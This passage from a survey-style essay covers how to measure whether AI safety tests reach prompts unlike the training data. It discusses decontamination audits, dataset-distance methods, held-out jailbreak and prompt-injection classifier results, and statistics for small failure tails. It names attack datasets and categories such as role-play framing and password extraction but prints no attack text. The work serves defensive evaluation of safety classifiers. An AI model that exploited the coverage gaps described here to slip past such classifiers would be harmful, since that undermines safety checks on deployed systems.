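The correction matters most for a small tail. Suppose the mixed set's 25 novel prompts are all variants of one role-play template. With the same correlation, they are equivalent to about seven independent prompts. If the model fails on 15 of the 25, the estimated failure rate is 60%, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 10 for 25 independent prompts.

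A result of no failures is also less reassuring when the prompts are clustered. With 25 independent prompts, it would put a 95% upper limit of about 11% on the failure rate for prompts of that kind. For clustered prompts, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families and raises the limit to about 23%. Putting the effective sample size into the ordinary formula would give about 33%, but Kaur warns against this because the correction is only an approximation for variances.

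Families also affect whether a test includes any of the tail. Suppose testers collect 500 prompts as 20 families of 25, and each family has a 5% chance of being novel. About 36% of such tests (0.95²⁰) would contain no novel prompts, and the rest would contain 25, 50, or occasionally more. With 500 independent prompts, a test without any novel prompts would be practically impossible. The distance measured on one test built from families can therefore be a poor predictor of the distance on the next test from the same source.

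Outsiders can rarely make the correction, because they need to know how failures are grouped. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models, and none gave this information. Only one result in those documents came with both an exact number of failures and an exact total.

Kaur's main example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which described four of 328 held-out prompts as producing a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failures by prompt. For one of the four prompts, only about half of the responses were affected. These figures aren't enough to calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

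### Five safety collections in six clusters

*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used a six-step analysis to compare which harms five safety collections cover: Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, a collection from the company Gretel, and AILuminate, a test from the industry group MLCommons. Some of these also serve as training data.

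1. Keep only opening messages flagged as harmful, and remove duplicates.
2. Remove prompts whose length is more than three standard deviations from the average.
3. Embed the rest with MiniLM.
4. Reduce each embedding to two numbers with UMAP, which links every point to its nearest neighbours and draws a map that keeps linked points close together.
5. Sort the points on the map into six clusters with k-means.
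6. Show GPT-4 four prompts from each cluster and have it choose a label from Aegis 2.0's list of harms.

The researchers calculated that they needed at least 1,635 prompts from each collection. They also tried MPNet as the encoder, t-SNE as the mapping method, and a second distance metric, then chose the fastest of the combinations that separated the clusters about equally well. In a talk on the study, Bennion listed the six labels: controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, guns and illegal weapons, criminal planning, hate, and privacy.

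To measure how well the clusters separate, the study uses the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b its average distance to the prompts in the nearest other cluster. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all prompts. It is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and near 0 for clusters that run into each other. The final map scored 0.472, which corresponds roughly to the nearest other cluster being 1.9 times as far away as the prompt's own.

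That figure describes the map, and the groups could be much less clearly separated in the original embeddings. The researchers chose the settings partly because they gave high silhouette scores, and UMAP tends to exaggerate the gaps between groups. They acknowledge that UMAP can distort distances and that reducing the dimensions loses information. Choosing six clusters was also a judgement call, since one standard method gave five and another gave six.

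The collections are spread unevenly over the clusters. Gretel's prompts concentrate on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm. The study shows this spread as coloured dots on the map but gives no counts by cluster, so readers can't calculate what share of one collection lies in clusters where another has few prompts.

Prompt length may explain part of the pattern. The median prompt has over 700 characters in both Gretel's collection and WildGuardMix, but only 55 to 136 in the other three. A developer who trains on WildGuardMix and tests on Aegis 2.0 therefore goes from long prompts to short ones, regardless of topic.

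A table of counts would be more informative than the map. The invented example below again uses a training set that is half fraud and half weapons, and compares it with three tests of 500 prompts.

| Cluster | Training set | Mixed set | Different proportions | Shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2,500 | 238 | 340 | 250 |
| Weapons | 2,500 | 237 | 160 | 250 |
| Role-play | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

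The mixed set and the set with different proportions have the same Jensen–Shannon divergence from the training set, but an analyst can see from the counts that only the mixed set contains something new, and can find the 25 prompts worth reading. The shifted set looks identical to the training set because none of its prompts moved far enough to change cluster. A developer would also need nearest-neighbour distances to notice that shift.

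With only six clusters, the role-play prompts might not get a cluster of their own. The study's clusters correspond to topics of harm, so elaborate role-play about drugs would probably be grouped with direct questions about drugs. Clusters made from existing collections also can't reveal a harm that every collection leaves out. Bennion gave the psychological effects of using AI as an example of a harm missing from the cluster map.

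UMAP can also hide a small tail by linking novel prompts to familiar ones. The study's chosen setting gives each prompt 30 neighbours, counting the prompt itself. A novel prompt in a group of 25 has only 24 others in its group, so at least five of its links go to familiar prompts. Those links may be weak, but they could pull the group towards the familiar prompts on the map. It is safer to count clusters or measure distances in the original embeddings and use UMAP only for illustration.

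### Audits of overlap with training data

Researchers more often check whether test prompts appear in the training data, a process called decontamination. The Allen Institute checked its published safety training sets against its safety tests. For the cleaned versions, *Tulu 3* lists reductions of 0.7% for WildJailbreak, 1.1% for WildGuardMix and 5.4% for a group of WildChat conversations with GPT-4.

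Those percentages are shares of the training data, so they don't measure how much of each test overlaps with it. WildJailbreak has about 262,000 prompts, so 0.7% is roughly 1,800, more than four times the number of text prompts in HarmBench. Those 1,800 prompts could match most of a small test, or just a few test prompts that have many copies in the training data. The share of test prompts with a match in the training data would distinguish these cases.

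Some audits do report that share. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) finished pretraining one copy of a small model on safety text and another on ordinary web text, then tested how well each model's refusals survived later training. Before comparing the two, they searched the safety text for their test prompts.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese model and its safety tests. The audit in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* is still the most detailed, and it covers much more than the Aegis-2.0 figure given earlier.

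| Audit | Test | Share of test found in training data |
|---|---|---|
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | Russian prompt injection | 27.1% |
| | Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% |
| | S-Eval attacks | 10.0% |
| | ToxicChat | 3.2% |
| | English prompt injection | 0.07% |
| Lu and colleagues | BeaverTails | 19.6% |
| | XSTest, harmful prompts | 1.5% |
| | AdvBench | 0.4% |
| *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* | Safety and over-refusal tests | 0% |

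The highest figures mostly come from shared sources. Lu and colleagues built their safety text partly from BeaverTails, and 185 of the 196 overlapping prompts were exact copies. They removed all 196 before reporting their main results. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro classifier had been trained on the source of the Russian prompt-injection test.

Deliberate screening can still miss a lot of overlap. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro developers had screened their training data against Aegis-2.0, but the stage that supplied most of the data removed only exact copies of whole messages at least 40 characters long. They had tried stricter rules, but one removed between 92% and 96% of the candidate training examples, and another removed too many harmless examples written to resemble harmful ones.

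The English prompt-injection result shows that a low match rate can be weak evidence that prompts are unfamiliar. The English and Russian tests are translations of the same original attacks, but the word-matching search found almost no matches in English. An encoder trained on both languages would probably place the translations close together, so a distance measure could detect familiarity that the search missed.

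Removing the overlapping prompts usually made little difference to the classifier's scores. On Aegis-2.0, its F1 stayed at 0.823 without the exact copies and fell to 0.809 under the strictest rule. The largest change was on S-Eval, where only one type of attack overlapped, with wrappers that appeared word for word in the training data. The classifier caught 99.6% of those attacks, and removing them lowered the share of attacks it caught from 80.6% to 78.4%.

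These small changes don't show that the classifier handles unfamiliar prompts well, because the prompts left after removing the copies still include paraphrases, translations and other prompts from the same sources. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* similarly cautions against treating the classifier's score on the Russian test as an independent estimate. The classifier missed only four of the 4,417 attacks in that test, so no removal could change the score much.

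Matching can also exaggerate overlap. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* found 73 matches across all its tests, none of them in the safety tests. The researchers read every match and found that only 19 were substantial overlaps with training datasets. Another 23 were old exam questions republished on websites, 26 were standard legal text that is identical wherever it is quoted, and five were coincidences such as well-known literature.

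The measured overlap also depends on the length of the matching text. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) checked the training data of a safety system for AI agents against two tests, ASB and AgentHarm. It searched for shared sequences of one to 13 words. Short sequences overlapped noticeably, mostly because they were common phrases, but the overlap reached zero at ten words. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but not against paraphrase.

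When two prompt sets share a source, finding no matching prompts between them is even weaker evidence that a model trained on one is unfamiliar with the other. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that a model trained on WildGuardMix may benefit from the familiar style of WildJailbreak's prompts.

In the running example, decontamination removes the test prompts closest to the training data, while the novel tail is the set of prompts farthest from it. A mixed set and a shifted set can both pass decontamination with no matches.

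### From finding matches to measuring coverage

Some developers already calculate most of the values needed for a coverage figure. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a decontamination process that combines word matching with embeddings. The process splits each benchmark question and training prompt into overlapping 512-byte passages and finds the highest cosine similarity between a passage from the question and one from the prompt. If that similarity is at least 0.75, or the prompt shares at least half of the question's word sequences, a language model judges whether the prompt reveals the question. The process removes the prompt if the model rates the leak as serious enough.

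The same similarity scores could show how unfamiliar a test is. The developer would save the highest score for each test prompt and publish a histogram. The share of prompts below a chosen score would be the unoccupied share, with every prompt treated as its own cluster and a minimum count of 1. Safety prompts would require an adjustment because each score comes from the best match between any two passages. A long role-play prompt would look familiar if a single paragraph of its story appeared in training, even if the request was new. Comparing embeddings of whole prompts would reduce this problem, provided the encoder could process them in full.

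Outsiders could compare a safety test with a model's training data if that data is public. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) embedded all the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3 into a chat model, including about two million examples from the first stage, 260,000 preference pairs and 169,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Comparing a 500-prompt safety test with the first-stage data would take about a billion similarity scores, which an ordinary computer can calculate in minutes. A developer with private training data could run the same comparison and publish the histogram of scores without revealing any of its prompts.

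## Results on the distant part of a safety test

Developers usually create a held-out set by splitting each collection of prompts at random. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for instance, keeps about 40% of each benchmark for testing. It notes that the scores measure generalisation within those benchmarks, not transfer to a different kind of prompt. To measure transfer, researchers separately score either prompts from a source left out of training or the test prompts least like the training data.

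### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's study of malicious prompts uses 18 datasets, ranging from direct harmful requests to instructions hidden in emails. Two share a system prompt, so Fomin combined them, leaving 17.

1. Run every prompt through Llama-3.1-8B and record the last layer's activations at the end of the user's message.
2. Leave out one dataset and train a logistic regression classifier on the others to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones.
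3. Test the classifier on the dataset left out.
4. Repeat for each dataset in turn.

Fomin also used ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the datasets together, divides them into five parts and tests on each part in turn. The AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation, meaning the classifier ranked a random malicious and harmless prompt in the wrong order 0.4% of the time. With whole datasets left out, the AUC was 0.912 and the error rate was 8.8%. Leaving out whole datasets also lowered the AUC for three other models, by about 0.08 for Gemma-3-27B and up to about 0.17 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

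Even the lower AUC combines very different results. The table shows some of them for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Prompts | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Harmless instructions | 10,000 | 99.6% |
| InjecAgent | Attacks hidden in tool outputs | 1,054 | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 520 | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 79.4% |
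| WildJailbreak | Mostly disguised harmful requests | 2,210 | 78.6% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 400 | 42.8% |

Across all the datasets, the classifier was right 81.8% of the time. HarmBench supplies only 0.4% of the prompts, so if the classifier had missed every one of them, overall accuracy would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

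AdvBench and HarmBench lie close together in the model's activations. Their average similarity was 0.625 to each other and 0.550 to other datasets. When Fomin left both out of training at once, accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on one therefore helps the classifier with the other, as their closeness suggests. But a single symmetric distance between them can't explain why the classifier caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other.

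HarmBench's copyright requests may account for some of the difference, because a request for song lyrics looks harmless, but they can't account for all of it. The classifier caught 171 of the 400 prompts, so even if it missed all 100 copyright requests, it caught only 57% of the other 300.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of token and model. When Fomin took the activations from the last token before the model's answer, accuracy on HarmBench rose to 65.0%, while accuracy on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, fell from 71.4% to 29.1%. With Qwen-3.5-2B, the classifier caught none of the InjecAgent attacks, although it had caught almost all of them with Llama. None of these changes would affect the distances between the datasets as measured with a text encoder.

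### Format and harm content

Using text embeddings, Fomin found an average similarity of 0.635 between prompts from the same dataset and 0.545 between prompts from different datasets. If the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between the centres of two typical datasets is 0.635 + 0.635 − 2 × 0.545 = 0.18. If the 25 novel prompts, which make up 5% of the mixed set, came from another such dataset, they would move the set's centre by a squared distance of only 0.05² × 0.18 = 0.00045.

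The classifier identified a prompt's source with 96.6% accuracy using a recoded version of the activations and 89.1% using the activations themselves, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Much of the difference between datasets may be in their format. Every Mosscap prompt includes the same instructions about keeping a password secret, LLMail's prompts are laid out as emails, and InjecAgent's contain tool definitions. A large distance between Mosscap and AdvBench could therefore come mainly from the password instructions, regardless of the harm in the requests.

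Vocabulary can also reveal the labels within a single dataset. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found that a bag of words, which records the words in a text but not their order, was enough to separate the labels in 14 public safety datasets.

Six of Fomin's datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a classifier that recognises a prompt's source can often infer its label. This only partly explains why accuracy is lower on datasets the classifier has not trained on, because the gap was still 12.5 points in five datasets with a more even mixture of malicious and harmless prompts.

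Removing format from the embeddings before measuring distance may also remove information about harm, because the same directions seem to carry both. Fomin tried something similar by removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent and by 1.75 overall. Removing random directions had almost no effect. It would be safer to write the same harmful requests in both the training format and the new one, then compare the failure rates.

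### Held-out sources and thinly covered topics

Majhi and colleagues reserved five sources for testing, including AdvBench and HarmBench. Two classifiers scored almost the same on shuffled sources but very differently on the held-out ones. LightGBM, a set of decision trees based mainly on word frequencies, fell from an F1 of 0.968 to 0.412. A fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which is a larger model, fell from 0.974 to 0.795.

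F1 is a poor guide here because 97% of the held-out test prompts are malicious, so a classifier that flags everything would score 0.985. The first two columns below give the share of attacks caught on each test, which is easier to interpret. The last column shows what would happen if 5% of attacks came from new sources and each classifier kept its shuffled-test performance on the rest.

| Classifier | Shuffled sources | Held-out sources | 5% from new sources |
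|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 95.9% | 26.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.1% | 66.5% | 95.6% |

A gap of 40 points on the new attacks shrinks to about three points overall. The classifier's confidence wouldn't reveal the problem either, since LightGBM labelled 72% of the held-out attacks harmless with high confidence. Majhi and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.981 for a third model, Mamba-130M, but its training mix may include the held-out sources.

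Plain accuracy has a similar problem when the parts of a test have different shares of harmful prompts. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that labeling every prompt in ToxicChat safe gives 92.7% accuracy. It therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the separate accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts, under which labeling every prompt safe scores 50%.

A detector can also score badly on unfamiliar prompts because they fall outside the task it was designed for. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, a detector of prompt injection, had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts, and attributes the drop to memorisation. But Fomin found that the same detector caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the direct harmful requests, which it wasn't designed to detect. The unseen prompts come from a set of such requests,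 so this mismatch, rather than memorisation, may explain the drop.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% fall in performance on prompts that don't come from public benchmarks. It suggests that the models' training data may contain the benchmark prompts, but the fall could also be due to the new prompts being harder.

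*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested language models that answer requests. It sorted prompts by type of harm and compared thinly covered categories, each making up less than 5% of the training data, with the rest. After a standard form of preference training, three models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in the thinly covered categories and 16.5% in the others. The thinly covered categories supply 14.0% of the training prompts but 38.6% of the test prompts, so the overall rate is about 21.6%. A staged training method lowered the rates to 7.5% in the thinly covered categories and 4.4% in the others.

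Prompts that weren't clearly harmful are an exception to this pattern. They make up 10.6% of the training data, yet the models gave harmful responses to 51.8% of such prompts in the test. Without that category, the harmful response rate for well-covered topics would be about 13.8%, and the gap between them and thinly covered topics would be wider.

### The least familiar part of WildJailbreak

The drops are smaller when the distant prompts come from a familiar source. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tests classifiers trained on WildGuardMix and, after a reviewer pointed out the overlap with WildJailbreak, adds results for a "hard-divergent" subset of 412 prompts. In each prompt, fewer than 7% of the word pairs match the training set, and the attack strategy, such as fictional framing or role-play with several characters, doesn't appear there.

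The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The embedding classifier is a simple baseline that uses the first-layer representations of the OLMo2-7B model. HERALD, the paper's own method, tracks how a prompt's representation changes from layer to layer. The last two entries are separate safety models.

| Classifier | All of WildJailbreak | Hard-divergent subset | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | 94.2 | 90.1 | 4.1 |
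| HERALD | 98.4 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 96.9 | 94.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 1.6 |

According to the paper, the two safety models' training had no overlap with WildGuardMix, so their scores shouldn't have changed if the subset were difficult only for classifiers trained on WildGuardMix. Their scores fell by about two points on average, so perhaps half of the embedding classifier's 4.1-point fall comes from harder prompts. With 412 prompts, each score on the subset has a standard error of roughly one to one and a half points, so the smallest fall is hard to distinguish from chance.

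Fomin's classifiers lost far more accuracy on some datasets. With the same detection method, accuracy on Mosscap fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when Mosscap was left out of the training data. The most likely reason for the difference between the studies is that Fomin removed the whole source, including its format, whereas the 412 prompts still have WildJailbreak's general style. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak also use the same technique to disguise requests, and low word overlap doesn't rule out paraphrases.

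Another result in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* supports this explanation. Training the embedding classifier on Aegis instead of WildGuardMix lowered its F1 on HarmBench from 93.8 to 82.4. This 11.4-point drop is nearly three times the drop from restricting the test to the hard-divergent prompts. The two training sets differ in size and labelling as well as in content, so unfamiliarity may not account for the whole drop.

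### Safety-training data ranked by similarity

Similarity can have the opposite effect when the second set is used for further training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied how well safety training survives when a customer later fine-tunes the model. They started with 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, paired with safe responses, and chose training subsets for each fine-tuning task as follows.

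1. Represent every safety example and every fine-tuning example by the final hidden state of a chat model without safety training, taken at the end of the response.
2. Compute each safety example's average cosine similarity to all the fine-tuning examples.
3. Rank the safety examples and take the 1,000 or 5,000 with the highest averages, the same number with the lowest, and a random selection.
4. Train a base model on general conversations together with one of these subsets, then fine-tune it on the task.

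The researchers did this with two Llama 2 models and two Gemma 2 models. Two of the tasks used only 100 examples: requests for lists, and harmful questions with harmful answers. The other two used Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and SAMSum, a set of conversations to summarise. The harmfulness score is the percentage of unsafe responses on the HEx-PHI safety test. The table gives scores with 5,000 safety examples.

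| Model and task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful answers | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, lists | 64.0% | 66.3% | 51.7% |

Without added defences, the model trained on the least similar examples was safer in 31 of 32 comparisons across models, tasks and subset sizes. The exception was Llama-2-7B with harmful answers. The largest gap was 20 points, for Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned on SAMSum with 1,000 safety examples. Many of the gaps are small enough that each could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why nearly all of them go in the same direction.

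Before fine-tuning, the two Llama-2-7B models with 5,000 examples had average scores of 7.0% and 6.7%. A developer going only by those scores would have considered them equally safe, though one stayed safer after fine-tuning. The evidence from Llama-2-13B is less clear. Its scores already differed before fine-tuning, at 16.7% for the most similar examples and 10.3% for the least similar, so part of the later gap isn't due to fine-tuning. Any two subsets of 5,000 from the 7,774 examples must also share at least 2,226, and this overlap probably makes the measured effect smaller.

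Hsiung and colleagues ranked individual examples by their average similarity to a set and didn't calculate a distance between whole sets. A small tail would still have little effect on their ranking. If the vectors have length 1, an example's average similarity to a set is its dot product with the set's centre, so the ranking depends only on where that centre lies. If 5% of a customer's data were harmful, those examples would carry only 5% of the weight in each average.

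### How precisely 25 prompts measure a failure rate

A separate score for the tail relies on far fewer prompts. Suppose the model fails on 15 of the mixed set's 25 novel prompts, a rate of 60%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 39% to 79%. If the true rate were 39%, the model would fail on 15 or more prompts only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 79%, the model would fail on 15 or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

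If the model also fails on 10 of the 475 familiar prompts, the overall rate is close to the 4.9% in the original example.

| Part of the mixed set | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 10 of 475 | 2.1% | 1.0% to 3.8% |
| Novel prompts | 15 of 25 | 60% | 39% to 79% |
| All prompts | 25 of 500 | 5.0% | 3.3% to 7.3% |

Twenty-five prompts are enough to show that the model fails much more often on novel prompts than on familiar ones. The bottom of the interval for the novel failure rate is ten times the top of the interval for the familiar rate. But 25 prompts are too few to measure progress. Suppose the developer retrains the model and it fails on 10 of the same 25 prompts instead of 15, with no new failures. If each of the five changes were equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time.

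These intervals assume independent prompts, and near-copies in the tail would widen them by reducing the effective sample size.

To measure a 60% failure rate to within five points either way, a tester needs about 370 novel prompts. At a tail share of 5%, a random sample would need about 7,400 prompts to include that many. It takes less work to collect a large pool, use embeddings to find the distant prompts, and run the model only on those and a sample of the rest. Writing hundreds of variations on the original 25 would take even less work, but would mostly produce near-copies.

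The tester then has to weight the results by the original shares. If half of a 500-prompt test is novel, the raw failure rate is 31%, but the weighted rate is still 4.9%. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for three ways of dividing 500 prompts, assuming the tail share is known.

| Familiar prompts | Novel prompts | Error in novel rate | Error in overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
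| 475 | 25 | 9.8 | 0.78 |
| 422 | 78 | 5.5 | 0.70 |
| 250 | 250 | 3.1 | 0.86 |

Including 78 novel prompts gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate, because failures vary much more among novel prompts than among familiar ones. Splitting the test evenly between novel and familiar prompts makes the estimated failure rate on novel prompts about three times as precise as in the original set, while the overall estimate loses little precision.

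Mistakes in identifying the tail also affect its measured failure rate. Suppose a distance threshold catches every novel prompt but also flags 5% of the familiar ones. Nearly half of the flagged prompts are then familiar, and the failure rate among flagged prompts is only about 32%, compared with the tail's true rate of 60%. With a stricter threshold that flags 1% of familiar prompts, the measured rate is about 51%.

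### Choosing the tail before seeing the answers

An analyst can define the distant part of a test in many ways, by changing the encoder, the threshold or the clusters. If the analyst tries several definitions after seeing the model's answers, one may select a group with a high failure rate by chance. Suppose that 25 of 500 prompts fail and that the failures do not depend on distance. A group of 25 prompts chosen in advance has about a 3% chance of containing four or more failures, a rate of at least 16%. If the analyst tries 20 unrelated definitions, there is a nearly 50% chance that at least one selects such a group.

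Fifteen failures in 25 would still be convincing after 20 attempts, but smaller differences might not be. This concern applies to the hard-divergent subset because the researchers built it after they had their main results. Its selection rule uses only the text of the prompts, which reduces the concern, but they could have chosen a different overlap limit or list of strategies.

Embeddings don't depend on the model's answers, so a tester can choose the encoder and threshold, list the distant prompts and publish the rule before running the model. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) took a similar precaution by choosing its final classifiers before using its external test. That test's 42,899 examples combine 1,400 source prompts with different models, attack techniques and settings, so they provide much less independent evidence than 42,899 unrelated prompts would.

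If the answers already exist, the tester can use half of the prompts to choose a definition and the other half to measure the failure rate. For the mixed set, this leaves only about 12 novel prompts in the second half. If seven of the 12 failed, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 28% to 85%.
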